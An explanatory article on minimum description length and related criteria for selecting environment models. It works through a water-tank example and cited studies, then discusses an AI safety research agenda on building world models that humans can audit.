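# Compression-based model selection and environment models that humans can audit

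## What is an environment model, and what would it mean to audit one?

Compression-based model selection compares models of the same data and selects the one with the shortest total description, which is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data with the model's help. Statisticians mostly use it to keep a model from fitting noise, but it may also be useful in AI safety. An AI system that plans ahead relies on a model of its surroundings, and people other than its builders may want to check that model before they trust the system. A short model might be easier to check than a long one, depending on what the model has to do and what the checking involves.

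### What the model predicts

An environment model, which many authors call a world model, predicts what an environment will do next, given the history so far and the action an agent now takes. (An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a robot or a pump controller.) Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines this kind of model as a probability distribution:

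p(next observation | history, action)

The history is the full list of past observations and actions. Fitting the model to recorded data means looking for the parameters that give the highest probability to the observations that followed.

The prediction has to use the whole history because an agent rarely sees everything that matters. Zhu calls the actual condition of the environment its state, and splits the prediction into a belief about the present state given the history, a rule for how the state changes under an action, and a rule for how a state produces an observation. The prediction averages over all the states that the history leaves possible. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes hidden state in its definition. It defines a world model as an internal model of hidden state, of how observations form and of how actions change things, so a model that only predicts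 observations does not qualify. The survey *World Models* (2026) emphasizes actions, since a model that takes them as input can be used to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of a "small-scale model" of reality inside the head. It reports that researchers still disagree about what such a model should represent and how faithfully. The predictive definition is the most convenient for an audit because anyone can compare a prediction with what happens.

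Agents use environment models mainly for planning. The agent runs several courses of action through the model, picks the one with the best predicted outcome, carries out its first step, and plans again once it sees the result. A developer can also let an agent practise inside the model, which saves trials in the real environment. Either way, the model's mistakes affect the agent's behaviour, and Zhu warns that the danger is greatest in situations unlike the training data. Safety checks need a model too, because showing that no action of a system will lead to harm requires an account of what its actions lead to. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes a world model one of the three parts of its scheme for proving AI systems safe, though such a proof holds only relative to that model.

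### One tank, three notations

For example, suppose an agent controls a pump that fills a water tank 100 cm deep, with a drain at the bottom. By Torricelli's law, water leaves a hole at a speed proportional to the square root of the depth above it, so a tank four times as full drains twice as fast. Each minute the pump raises the level by u cm, where the agent chooses u between 0 and 6, and the drain lowers it by half the square root of the level. When the level is above 80 cm, a relief valve opens and lowers it by another 4 cm a minute. About once in 10,000 openings the valve sticks shut, and it stays shut until somebody frees it. The agent can read the level but cannot see the valve.

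As a formula, with x for the level and t for the minute, the model is

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) − 0.5 √x(t) − 4 v(t)

where v is 1 if the level is above 80 and the valve works, and 0 otherwise. The chance of sticking turns this into a distribution over next levels. Continuous noise does the same: *Universal Quantizer Design for Identification of Systems with Memory* (2026) adds random terms to the square-root equations of a pair of tanks. The history matters here as well. A single reading of 85 does not reveal the state of the valve, but a reading of 85 followed by 86.4, with the pump at full, shows that it has stuck, because a working valve would have brought the level down to 82.4.

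Symbolic regression searches for both the structure and the numbers of a formula of this sort that fits data, whereas ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a fixed form. It tries x, √x and more elaborate expressions for the drain, and usually favours the shorter of two formulas that fit equally well. Some methods use expert knowledge to narrow the search. *Equation Discovery for Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) supplies a library of model components for water tanks in which the outflow may follow a square-root, linear or exponential law, and uses the data to choose the law.

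The same tank as a short program:

```
def step(level, previous, pump, stuck):
    if level > 80 and previous <= 80 and random() < 0.0001:
        stuck = True
    relief = 4 if level > 80 and not stuck else 0
    new = level + pump - 0.5 * sqrt(level) - relief
    return max(0, new), stuck
```

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of a program that meets a specification or reproduces observations. Large language models now do much of this writing. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write a runnable simulator of a video game from records of states, actions and the resulting states. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from plain-language rules, which a language model turns into code. Programs can represent conditions and memory well, so the stuck valve, which the formula handles with a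 side remark about v, can have its own variable.

A neural predictor is an environment model stored in the trained weights of a neural network. For the tank, a small one might take in the last ten levels and the last ten pump settings, pass them through 64 hidden units, and output a mean and a spread for the next level. That comes to 1,474 numbers. Training spreads the effects of the square root and the threshold at 80 over many weights, so neither can be found in one place. Networks of about this size are used on real tanks. In *ASIA* (2026), an AI agent searching for a good model of a two-tank system chose a network with 64 hidden states. Models that predict camera images are far larger. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as compressing each image into a list of numbers, stepping that list forward in time,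 and expanding the result into a predicted image. The numbers in the list do not map easily onto physical quantities such as position or speed, which rules out physical guarantees based on the model.

### Four tasks in an audit

An audit is a review in which people other than the model's builder try to establish what the model predicts and where it is wrong. It involves at least four tasks: predicting the model's output by hand, finding an error in the model, checking a safety property, and judging whether the model matches the world.

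A person can predict the formula's output with arithmetic. When the level is 64 and the pump is at 3, the formula gives 64 + 3 − 4 = 63. Researchers have tested people on this task. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) had participants work out the output of decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks, then do it again for a changed input. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) scored people on multiple-choice questions about what a formula would return.

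Finding an error also requires some idea of what the model ought to contain. A reviewer who reads 90 where the program should have 80 will notice only if she knows the valve. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that making a model's output easier to predict does not always make its errors easier to catch. They showed people the same price predictions for New York apartments, and varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether its coefficients were visible. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing its output. Yet in the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments.

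A safety property covers every possible course of events, so no number of individual predictions can prove that it holds. For the tank, the obvious property is that the level never passes 100. It fails if the agent may leave the pump at 6, because with the valve stuck the level rises from 80 and passes 100 in the sixteenth minute. If the pump is capped at 5, the property holds even with a stuck valve. At a level of 100 the drain removes exactly 5, so the level stays the same, and from any lower level the next level is below 100. This argument is short enough to check by eye, which is largely why water tanks are a standard example in formal verification. Nobody could do the same by eye with 1,474 weights. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) models a tank as a small program whose controller may choose only an inflow that the remaining space can hold until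 the next choice, and requires every run to stay within the limits. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) takes a tank with constant flows and reduces the no-overflow condition to whether certain inequalities have a solution.

A reviewer can do all of this at a desk, but checking whether the model matches the world takes measurements. Jones, Fabusola and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian reversal of the liquid level trajectory in a draining tank*, drilled a hole in a plastic kitchen container, let it drain, and compared the water level with the square-root law's prediction. The prediction fit well until the container was about half empty. Near the bottom, the real level was up to about 1 cm above the calculated one, an error that a reader could not have spotted from the formula alone. Surface tension and viscosity probably slow the last of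 the water.

Automatic checks do not close this gap either. Schwoebel and colleagues call a program "verified" if it parses, runs without violating a set of declared conditions and, optionally, passes review by a second language model. When a weak language model wrote the code, every program passed, but none reproduced all branches of the true rules exactly. Rare events are even harder to check because the log may not contain any. A log with 1,000 valve openings has about a 90% chance of containing no stuck valve, and a model that omits sticking would then fit the log perfectly.

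The tasks also differ in how much of the model a person has to hold in mind. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes the transparency of a whole model, of its individual parts and of the algorithm that trains it. A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The tank formula is both. A model of a chemical works with 300 linked tanks could be decomposable but not simulatable, so that people understand every line but can't work out what the plant will do. That might be enough to catch a mistyped threshold, but not to rule out an overflow caused by interactions between the tanks.

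A short model can also be hard to interpret. *PH-Symb* (2026) presents a method that turns measurements into explicit equations. For a real pair of tanks, it produced equations with 28 coefficients in total, which fit in a few lines of print. A patient reader could calculate their output by hand. But the variables are coordinates that the method derived from the data, and the coefficients do not correspond directly to the physical parameters of the tanks, so the reader cannot tell which term represents the drain. Lipton concludes that no class of model is inherently readable, since a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

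### Accuracy, cost and legibility

We can compare models by their accuracy, the resources needed to find them (computing time, data and expert labour), and their legibility. Accuracy is how closely a model's predictions match what happens, tested on data that wasn't used to fit it. Legibility is how well a person can predict and explain the model's behaviour, and find its faults, by reading it.

The two tanks in *PH-Symb* come from a public benchmark on which researchers have tried dozens of methods. The input is the voltage of a pump, the output is a sensor reading of the level in the lower tank, and the upper tank can overflow. *Non-intrusive nonlinear reduced-order modeling with variable projection* (2026) collects results on this benchmark, and physical equations that include the overflow have the lowest error, 0.18 volts. A neural network that learns rates of change reached 0.33, and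 an LSTM, a common type of network for sequences, reached 0.45 after between a minute and an hour of computing. The paper's own method reached 0.51 in 1.8 seconds. The table gives no time for the physical equations, but computing time wouldn't reflect their main requirement, which is an expert who knows to include the overflow.

Legibility is harder to quantify. *Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) lists error and time for such benchmarks alongside an approximate score from 1 (fully "white-box") to 10 (fully "black-box"). This is better than leaving legibility out, but a single number cannot show which of the four audit tasks a model supports.

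The size of a model's file is easy to measure, but it does not track accuracy. Deleting the square root from the tank program shortens the file but makes its predictions of the drainage wrong. *Learning regime-dependent governing equations* (Mitrai, Liu and Sanoja, 2026) gives an example with two simulated tanks joined by a pipe, where the direction of flow depends on which tank is fuller. A standard method returned a one-line formula with four terms, which had an error of 2.53 on a test run. The correct law needs a condition and two formulas, and a model of that form had an error of 0.00096.

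A model's size also doesn't indicate how much work it took to find. *PH-Symb* got its 28-coefficient model by pruning one with 416 coefficients, so the smaller model took extra work, and the pruning raised the error from 0.26 to 0.35 volts. Smaller files aren't necessarily easier to read, either. Removing a program's comments and meaningful names makes it shorter but harder to read, and zipping it shrinks it further but makes it unreadable. Storing a network's weights with 8 bits each instead of 32 cuts the file to a quarter of its size without making the network any easier to understand.

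Description length in the compression sense partly fixes this, because it also includes the length of the data when encoded using the program. A program with the wrong drain law may be a few characters shorter, but the encoding then needs a correction at every measurement. The total still leaves out the effort of searching for the program and how easily a person can read it, so any gain in legibility would have to be a by-product.

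The hope is that compression will produce environment models that people can audit. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) argues that researchers should build auditable models instead of explaining trained ones afterwards, and proposes designing them with checkpoints that people can understand. Compression would pursue the same goal less directly, by removing whatever does not improve predictions enough to justify its length. What remains might be brief enough to read. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets, because it had learned a vast patchwork of local rules instead of a consistent street map. The example makes compression attractive because a street map is shorter than the patchwork and people can read one. For the hope to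 hold in general, the shortest description of an environment would have to be short enough for a person to understand, and its parts would have to correspond to things the person can recognise, such as streets or valves.

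## How does compression choose between models?

One can think of a total description as a message from someone who has the data to someone who does not. Nobody has to send the message, because its length can be calculated from the probabilities that each model gives to the data and a convention for writing models down.

### A message in two parts

Suppose an engineer switches off the water tank's pump and measures how far the level falls in one minute from each of 100 starting levels, spread evenly up to 80 cm. The true law is y = 0.5√h, where h is the starting level and y is the fall, both in cm. The measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, and the engineer records each fall to the nearest 0.01 cm. A colleague who already has the starting levels wants the 100 falls exactly as recorded.

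Without a model, the engineer can only number the possible readings. The falls range from 0 to about 4.5 cm, so there are about 450 possible readings, and identifying one of 450 equally likely readings takes log 450 units of information. Base-2 logarithms give bits. Work on equations mostly uses natural logarithms, which give nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Each reading takes ln 450 ≈ 6.1 nats, and the whole list takes about 610 nats.

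With a model, the engineer sends the formula, then sends each reading as a departure from the formula's prediction. Small departures are more common than large ones, so they should get shorter codewords. Claude Shannon showed that the best code gives an outcome of probability P a codeword of length −log P. For normally distributed errors of 0.1 cm, the average reading takes 3.7 nats and the whole list takes about 372. The formula takes about 11 nats, as worked out below, so the total is 383.

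This scheme is a two-part code:

L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H)

Here L(H) is the length of the model (H for hypothesis) and L(D|H) is the length of the data once the receiver has the model. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, then for N readings

L(D|H) = (N/2) ln(2πσ²) + Σ(y − prediction)² / 2σ²

plus a constant for the rounding of the readings, which is the same for every model and drops out of the comparison. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, describe the two extremes. A formula that passes through every point leaves no departures to send but is probably very long itself, while the formula "0" costs nothing and leaves all the data to be sent. The shortest total usually lies in between.

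A drain law that is too simple shows the trade-off. The formula y = θh, which makes the fall proportional to the level, takes 2 nats less to write than y = θ√h. But its predictions are typically wrong by 0.6 cm, and even if the engineer widens the assumed error to match, the readings take about 186 nats more to encode.

### The link to Bayesian probability

The same rule follows from Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of a model given the data is P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D). Taking negative logarithms gives

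−ln P(H|D) = −ln P(H) − ln P(D|H) + ln P(D)

The last term is the same for every model. If the code gives each model a codeword of length −ln P(H), the other two terms are L(H) and L(D|H), and the model with the shortest message is also the most probable. Conversely, any convention for writing models down implies a prior, in which a model that takes L nats to state has probability proportional to e^−L. The difference in message length between two models therefore gives their odds. If one accepts the prior, a model whose message is 7 nats shorter is about 1,100 times as probable.

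In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) answer the objection that a penalty on long formulas is arbitrary. An analyst who leaves out the prior P(H) treats all formulas as equally likely before seeing the data. Because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, this puts nearly all the prior probability on long ones.

### How precisely to state a parameter

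The drain coefficient is a real number that could have endless digits, so the engineer has to round it. Let Δ be the spacing between the values the code can express. Stating θ takes ln(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus ln 2 for the sign. A coarser spacing reduces this length, but the rounded value gives worse predictions, so the data take more nats to send.

How much longer depends on the Fisher information, I, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. An error of d in θ adds ½Id² nats. Rounding makes d equally likely to be anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, which gives d² an average of Δ²/12, so the average loss is IΔ²/24. Bartlett and colleagues choose the spacing that minimises IΔ²/24 − ln Δ, and the answer is

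Δ = √(12/I)

For the tank, I is 400,000, the sum of the starting levels divided by σ². The best spacing is then 0.0055, and stating θ takes 5.2 nats. A spacing ten times coarser would shorten the statement of θ by 2.3 nats but lengthen the encoding of the readings by about 50. A spacing a thousand times finer would lengthen the statement of θ by 6.9 nats and shorten the encoding of the readings by at most half a nat. Since I grows in proportion to the number of readings, four times as many readings justify one more bit of precision.

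Two schools of statistics built on this reasoning. Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced what became minimum message length (MML) in 1968, in work on sorting objects into classes. MML is openly Bayesian. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior for the models and their parameters, and they use the code whose messages are shortest on average under that prior. Suppose the engineer has measured the drain hole and is sure that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. That range contains about 36 steps of Δ, so stating θ takes ln 36 ≈ 3.6 nats instead of 5.2, but the code has no codeword for a θ of 0.7.

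Jorma Rissanen, who proposed minimum description length (MDL) in 1978, wanted to avoid prior beliefs of this kind. A two-part MDL code represents θ by the number of steps of Δ between zero and θ, written in a general-purpose code for integers that gives larger numbers longer codewords. Later work on MDL often evaluates a code by its worst case instead of its average under a prior. It also includes codes that never state the parameters, such as prequential codes, which predict each reading from the earlier ones.

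In practice the two schools often select the same model. *Priors For Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2023) shows how to turn one kind of code into the other for equations. The analyst replaces the integer code for each parameter with a code based on a prior, and rounds the parameters accordingly.

### A description length for equations

Choosing between equations also requires a length for the equation's structure. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, who are astrophysicists, gave this formula in their 2022 paper:

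L(D) = −ln P(D|θ̂) + k ln n + Σ ln c − (p/2) ln 3 + Σ (½ ln I + ln |θ̂|)

The first term is the length of the data when the parameters have their best-fitting values θ̂. The second is the length of the structure. One can draw any formula as a tree in which each operator, variable and parameter is a node. If the tree has k nodes and the formula uses n different symbols, there are n^k ways to fill the nodes, and it takes ln n^k = k ln n nats to say which one is meant. The third term pays for whole-number constants c, such as the 2 in 2x. The rest is the cost of stating the p parameters, with the best spacing Δ already substituted. (The signs contribute p ln 2, which combines with the 12 in Δ to leave −(p/2) ln 3.)

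The result is a slight underestimate because a real message would also have to specify which symbols are in use and mark where each number ends. The formula also omits the half nat per parameter that rounding adds at the best spacing.

For the tank, the tree of θ√h has four nodes (×, θ, √ and h) and four symbols, so encoding the structure takes 4 ln 4 ≈ 5.5 nats. Adding the 5.2 nats for θ gives the 11 nats used earlier.

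Now suppose a search proposes that the drain also has a slight ripple:

y = θ₁√h + θ₂ sin(θ₃h)

This tree has 11 nodes and uses six distinct symbols (+, ×, √, sin, θ and h), counting the fitted constants as one. Its structure therefore takes 11 ln 6 ≈ 19.7 nats to encode. Adding the ripple must shorten the encoding of the readings by at least 14.2 nats just to offset the extra structure. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds favour the plain square root by 1.4 million to one.

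Chance rarely produces a saving large enough to overcome that. If the true law has no ripple and the search tries 100 unrelated values of θ₃, the best of them typically saves about 4 nats by matching accidental patterns in the errors. Only about one search in 100,000 would save more than 14 nats. The typical ripple would also be only about 0.04 cm high, which is less than the best spacing for θ₂, 0.05 cm. Bartlett and colleagues follow Rissanen in setting such a small parameter to zero, which removes the ripple.

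Two older criteria are much more likely to accept a false ripple. For each fitted parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 1 nat to the length of the data, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds ½ ln N, which is 2.3 nats for 100 readings. Neither adds anything for the model's structure. The ripple has two extra parameters, so it needs to save only 2 nats under AIC and 4.6 under BIC. In the same search, AIC would accept a false one almost every time and BIC about one time in five.

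Compression can also reject real structure when there are too few readings. Suppose the drain did have a ripple with a height of 0.1 cm, repeating about every 13 cm of depth. With 100 readings, including the ripple would shorten the description of the data by about 25 nats and lengthen the description of the formula by about 20, so compression would select the longer formula. With 50 readings, it would shorten the data's description by about 12 nats and lengthen the formula's by about 19, so compression would select the shorter formula even though it is wrong.

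The same thing happens with real data. Bartlett and colleagues applied their formula to 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times. The formulas below predict the square of the expansion rate from x, which is 1 plus the redshift and is larger for earlier times. The lengths are in nats.

| Formula | Data | Structure | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀x² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
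| θ₀x^θ₁ | 8.35 | 6.93 | 5.08 | 20.36 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x^θ₂ | 7.27 | 11.27 | 6.52 | 25.06 |

The standard formula in cosmology, the one with x³, had a longer description than 38 others. It fits the data about 1 nat better than θ₀x², but its structure takes 7 more nats to describe. This is weak evidence against the standard formula, because with 32 measurements and errors of about 20%, a better fit cannot save enough nats to offset much extra structure. When the researchers simulated data from the standard formula, it needed roughly 1,000 measurements of that quality to have the shortest description. With errors of 5%, ten measurements were enough.

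### The choice of language

The term k ln n depends on which symbols the language contains. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) uses the tangent as an example. If the language has a tangent symbol, tan(x) has two nodes and the term is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.4 nats. If it has only sines and cosines, the same function must be written sin(x)/cos(x), and the term rises to 5 ln 4 ≈ 6.9 nats. Similarly, if the language for the tank has powers but no square root, the drain law becomes θ₁h^θ₂, and the search has to fit the exponent and encode it as a second parameter. That adds about 7 nats, although the predictions are the same.

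The cosmology table has another example of this. The language had no symbol for the number 3, so x³ was written as x·x·x, which made the structure of the standard formula longer than that of the more general formula below it.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of general-purpose programming language can affect the length of the shortest program that outputs some data. That length, in a fixed language, is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. For any two general-purpose languages, one can write an interpreter for the first in the second. A program in the first language then runs in the second with the interpreter attached, so the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever the data. The choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because the savings from a better model grow while the interpreter's length stays fixed. Guimerà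 and Sales-Pardo make the same point about priors, which add a fixed term and lose their influence as observations accumulate.

With little data, the constant can determine which model is chosen. An interpreter for a practical programming language takes thousands of bits, while the square-root law saved about 230 nats (330 bits) on the engineer's whole list. The theorem also doesn't apply to restricted formula languages, some of which cannot express the right law at any length.

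Cosmology again shows how much the language can matter. For a set of 1,590 exploding stars, the shortest description used the formula θ₀x^x, which has few nodes and few symbols but doesn't resemble the formulas used in physics. In their 2023 paper, Bartlett and colleagues replaced k ln n with a prior that gives shorter codewords to familiar combinations of operators. They learned it from 161 scientific equations, most of them from physics textbooks. With this prior, the four best formulas were all sums of powers of x, and the standard cosmological formula ranked fourth.

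Desmond reports a more extreme case from the theory of the very early universe, where there are effectively only three measured numbers to fit. The best formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) with k ln n, and θ₀(θ₁ + (ln φ)²) with a prior learned from published theories.

The freedom to choose the description language is useful for an audit because the language can favour models built from familiar concepts. A language with symbols for "valve" and "drain", for example, would favour models made of valves and drains. But a model's builder could also cheat by defining a symbol for a favourite formula, which would shorten that formula's description. Reviewers would have to know what the language was and check that its designer had fixed it before seeing the data.

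### Tests on data

Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested the criteria on seven known functions. For each function, they generated 100 training points and added noise with a standard deviation one tenth of the function's own. They then made 100 alternative formulas by replacing a random part of the true formula with a random expression and fitting the constants. They kept only alternatives that fitted the training points better than the true formula did, so every alternative was overfitted. The table shows where each criterion ranked the true formula among these alternatives.

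| Criterion | Mean rank of the true formula | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 5.14 | 2 | 8 |
| BIC | 6.00 | 2 | 11 |
| AIC, corrected for small samples | 7.42 | 4 | 12 |
| AIC | 8.85 | 4 | 15 |
| Bootstrap estimate of error | 31.71 | 7 | 74 |
| Training error | 61.71 | 21 | 91 |

Training error differs greatly from the criteria that penalize complexity. MDL and BIC differ little from each other, though BIC ranked the true function higher than MDL did in four of the seven cases. No criterion ever ranked it first. This is not surprising under MDL, because every rival fitted the training points better, so any rival that was also shorter to state had a shorter total description length.

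MDL did better on prediction. For six of the seven functions, its top choices had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new points. On the seventh, a ratio of polynomials with powers up to four, MDL favoured formulas that were too small to capture the function's full shape. The bootstrap estimate, which favoured larger formulas, did better there.

Results on real datasets were less encouraging. *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) tested on 20 real datasets how well five criteria, computed from the training data, ranked formulas by their error on test data. No criterion was reliable on all of them. Those that mostly reward accuracy tended to overfit, and those that mostly reward simplicity tended to underfit. Soltani and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why their own result differed. The real data may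 have violated the assumptions about noise, and the candidates came from actual searches instead of from deliberately damaging a true formula.

In *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions*, Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison that also used candidates from actual searches. It covered 34 synthetic and real problem settings, with 100 runs each. They estimated an 89% probability that the formula selected by description length would have a lower test error than the one selected by AIC, and a 73% probability that it would have a lower test error than the one selected by BIC. The differences were largest on small datasets. On one with 64 training rows, the formulas selected by AIC and BIC typically predicted worse than simply using the average, while those selected by description length accounted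 for about 80% of the variance.

Most of the benefit came from the penalty on structure. When Kronberger and colleagues added the same penalty to BIC, it did as well as the full description length, so penalising each parameter carefully made no measurable difference to the predictions. A search that minimised description length more directly found formulas with shorter descriptions, but they predicted no better.

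The structure term can be adjusted. These researchers left constants and parameters out of the count, which improved results slightly. Counted that way, the ripple in the tank would have a structure term of 9.6 nats instead of 14.2.

This is good evidence that a penalty for structure helps, and it fits an earlier result. Operon, a symbolic regression program, came fourth in a 2022 competition. According to *GECCO2022 Symbolic Regression Competition*, it got the best overall score in a new experiment on the synthetic problems when MDL was used to choose from its final list of formulas. The study by Ramlan and colleagues required a correct ordering of the candidates, which is harder than making the one good choice the other studies required. That may explain part of the disagreement.

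### When the noise assumption is wrong

All of these criteria use a probability for the data, which requires an assumption about the errors. Soltani and colleagues gave AIC, BIC and MDL the true noise level, which nobody has for real data. The assumed noise level determines how much an improvement in fit counts against added structure. If the engineer assumed that the tank's errors were 0.03 cm when they were really 0.1 cm, every squared departure would count 11 times too much. The false ripple that saved 4 nats would then appear to save about 40, more than enough to justify including it. If the engineer assumed errors of 0.3 cm, a real ripple of 0.1 cm would appear to save less than 3 nats and would be left out.

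Estimating the noise from the departures themselves, as Kronberger and colleagues do, mostly avoids this mistake, but it doesn't help when the errors are correlated. If the tank's logger writes every reading ten times, the formula for L(D|H) treats the copies as separate evidence. An accidental pattern worth 4 nats then counts as 40, and the selected model includes the ripple. Sensor readings taken in quick succession cause a milder version of this problem, because a sensor that reads slightly high now will probably still read high a second later.

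This may have happened in the one dataset where AIC clearly did best in the comparison by Kronberger and colleagues, which recorded temperatures, flows and pressures from a distillation tower. The data were a time series, shuffled before it was split into training and test rows. The researchers think the errors were therefore not independent, although their formula assumes they are. The shuffling also put similar stretches of the record in both sets, so an overfitted model would have looked accurate on the test rows. Dependent errors are likely to be common for environment models, because developers usually fit them to logs recorded over time. Developers can model the errors as well, for example with a term for slow drift in the sensor, but that term adds to the description length and they have to get it right.

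Even with a correct noise model, the shortest description leaves out rules for events that never occur in the log. If the tank's log contains no stuck valve, the lines of the program that describe one add to L(H) without reducing L(D|H). If the log included a single minute with the valve stuck, the shortest description would keep those lines. A model without them would predict a level 4 cm too low, an error of 40 standard deviations, and encoding that one reading would take about 800 extra nats.

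## Is there a theoretical reason for the shortest model to be readable?

The formulas for description length contain no term for readability to humans. If short models tend to be readable, the reason must lie in the world they describe or in the language they are written in. In *Research Agenda* (2025), AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that both help. The post opens the series *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, which proposes building a very capable environment model without an agent attached and using its knowledge to make AI safe.

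The model would be large. Ruthenis compares reading it to understanding "a vast complex codebase" while learning new physics from a textbook. In Lipton's terms, it would be decomposable but not simulatable: a reviewer could find and understand any one part but could not hold the whole model in mind at once.

### From chunks to short descriptions

The argument starts from how people understand complicated things. Working memory holds only a few items, so people break a subject into chunks. They understand the body as organs, organs as tissues and tissues as cells. They also reason from a general event to a single case, as when an analyst works out what a recession means for one company without doing so for every other. Each step is "locally simple", meaning simple for someone who has already taken the earlier steps. Ruthenis infers that the world must have a structure that allows such steps,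 because otherwise chunking would not work so well.

John Wentworth and David Lorell are trying to state this mathematically in a line of research called the natural abstractions agenda. On this account, a system's high-level state is the information that all its low-level parts share, and the parts are independent of one another given that state. Suppose 300 tanks fill from one water main. The high-level state is the pressure in the main, which affects every tank, so the levels tend to rise and fall together. Once an observer knows the pressure, one tank's level gives no further information about another's.

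The next step is compression. A description that treats each tank separately repeats the information about the pressure 300 times. If the pressure takes 10 bits a minute to record, storing it once saves 2,990 bits a minute. Storing shared rules once also saves space. The tank program has about 250 characters, so 300 copies take about 75,000. One copy, plus a 20-character line for each tank's drain coefficient and valve threshold, takes about 6,250. Ruthenis concludes that the shortest lossless description of the world would state each shared regularity once, at the level where it belongs, and would therefore have the kind of hierarchy that people use.

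Such a description might still use symbols that nobody understands. To prevent this, Ruthenis would measure length in a language that people can read, such as Python. A neural network is expensive in Python because the program has to list every weight. At 8 bits per weight, the small tank network takes about 12,000 bits, while the tank program takes about 2,000 at 8 bits per character. (This comparison assumes a two-part code.)

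Python may be a poor language for describing the world, in which case the shortest description would begin by defining a better language. Ruthenis argues that people could learn that language. The shortest definition of a new concept builds it from the simplest concepts available, so each definition should be a short step from earlier ones. A reader could pick any part of the model, trace its terms back to definitions in plain Python, and then work forward, learning the new terms on the way.

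This step seems to be the weakest. A chain of short definitions may not be easy for people to follow. Textbooks are much longer than a list of their definitions because students need examples, special cases and the same idea in several forms, all of which a compressor would delete. A commenter on the agenda pointed out that Python would have to stay readable whatever it was describing. Some Python programs are hard to understand for reasons other than length, and terse ones can be the hardest. The reply was that such programs may not come up, because the universe is understandable, but this makes the last step depend on the first.

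Ruthenis also expects, based on the invariance theorem, that making the model readable adds only a constant to its length. But that constant is the length of an interpreter, which lets a program run in another language without making it readable. For example, a Python file containing an interpreter for an unfamiliar language and a long program in that language is a Python program, but it is no easier to read than the original.

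### Objections and replies

Several readers of the agenda objected in the comments. One denied that people can read their own knowledge of the world. People who ride a bicycle or touch-type cannot explain how they do it well enough to transfer the skill to their other hand. Everyone with normal vision sees in perspective, yet drawing in perspective takes years to learn. Native speakers produce grammatical sentences and notice ungrammatical ones, but somebody has to teach them the rules. The objector thought the same was true of experts in most fields, whom a powerful model would have to outperform.

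Ruthenis replied that every concept a person can name and reason with, such as "cat" or "tree", is a readable part of that person's model. People cannot break most of these concepts down into basic operations, but the readable parts include all of science and technology. The objector answered that science is a poor example, because scientists can only build on each other's work when they can explain it. A scientist's own thinking, such as a sense of which problems are promising, is often impossible to put into words.

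That answer weakens the argument considerably. Shared knowledge is explainable partly because people discard or fail to pass on whatever they can't explain, so we can infer little from it about the knowledge a compressor would find. The argument is stronger for an engineered environment such as a pumping station, where people designed the parts and wrote down what each one does.

The same objector doubted that a readable model could compete, and made a wild guess that one derived from GPT-10, and as clear to people as their own knowledge, would be about as useful as GPT-6. Another commenter argued that such a gap would arise because computing power grows exponentially while the supply of researchers hardly grows, so methods that need human labour fall behind those that need only computation. Ruthenis answered that everything except the final reading would be automatic, and that people would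 read only the modules they cared about, which assumes that such modules exist.

A third objection came from a researcher in program induction, the field that tries to infer programs from data, who wrote that the agenda would need a revolution in the field, or even a complete solution to its central problem. Researchers there have proposed hierarchical representations for decades, so the idea gives the agenda no particular advantage. Ruthenis replied that a problem's difficulty depends on the tools, and that before the car, travelling at 120 km/h might have looked like a problem in horse breeding. The agenda would use other tools, from information theory, deep learning and the natural abstractions work, but Ruthenis preferred to give the detailed reasons for optimism in private.

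The public plan has large gaps. It divides the work into three problems: learning an abstraction from many examples, recognising a known abstraction in different variables, and sorting raw data into sets of examples. The first two depend on each other, because learning an abstraction requires examples, and recognising examples requires already knowing the abstraction. Solving the third is supposed to break this circle, but in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (2025), Ruthenis reports having done little work on it.

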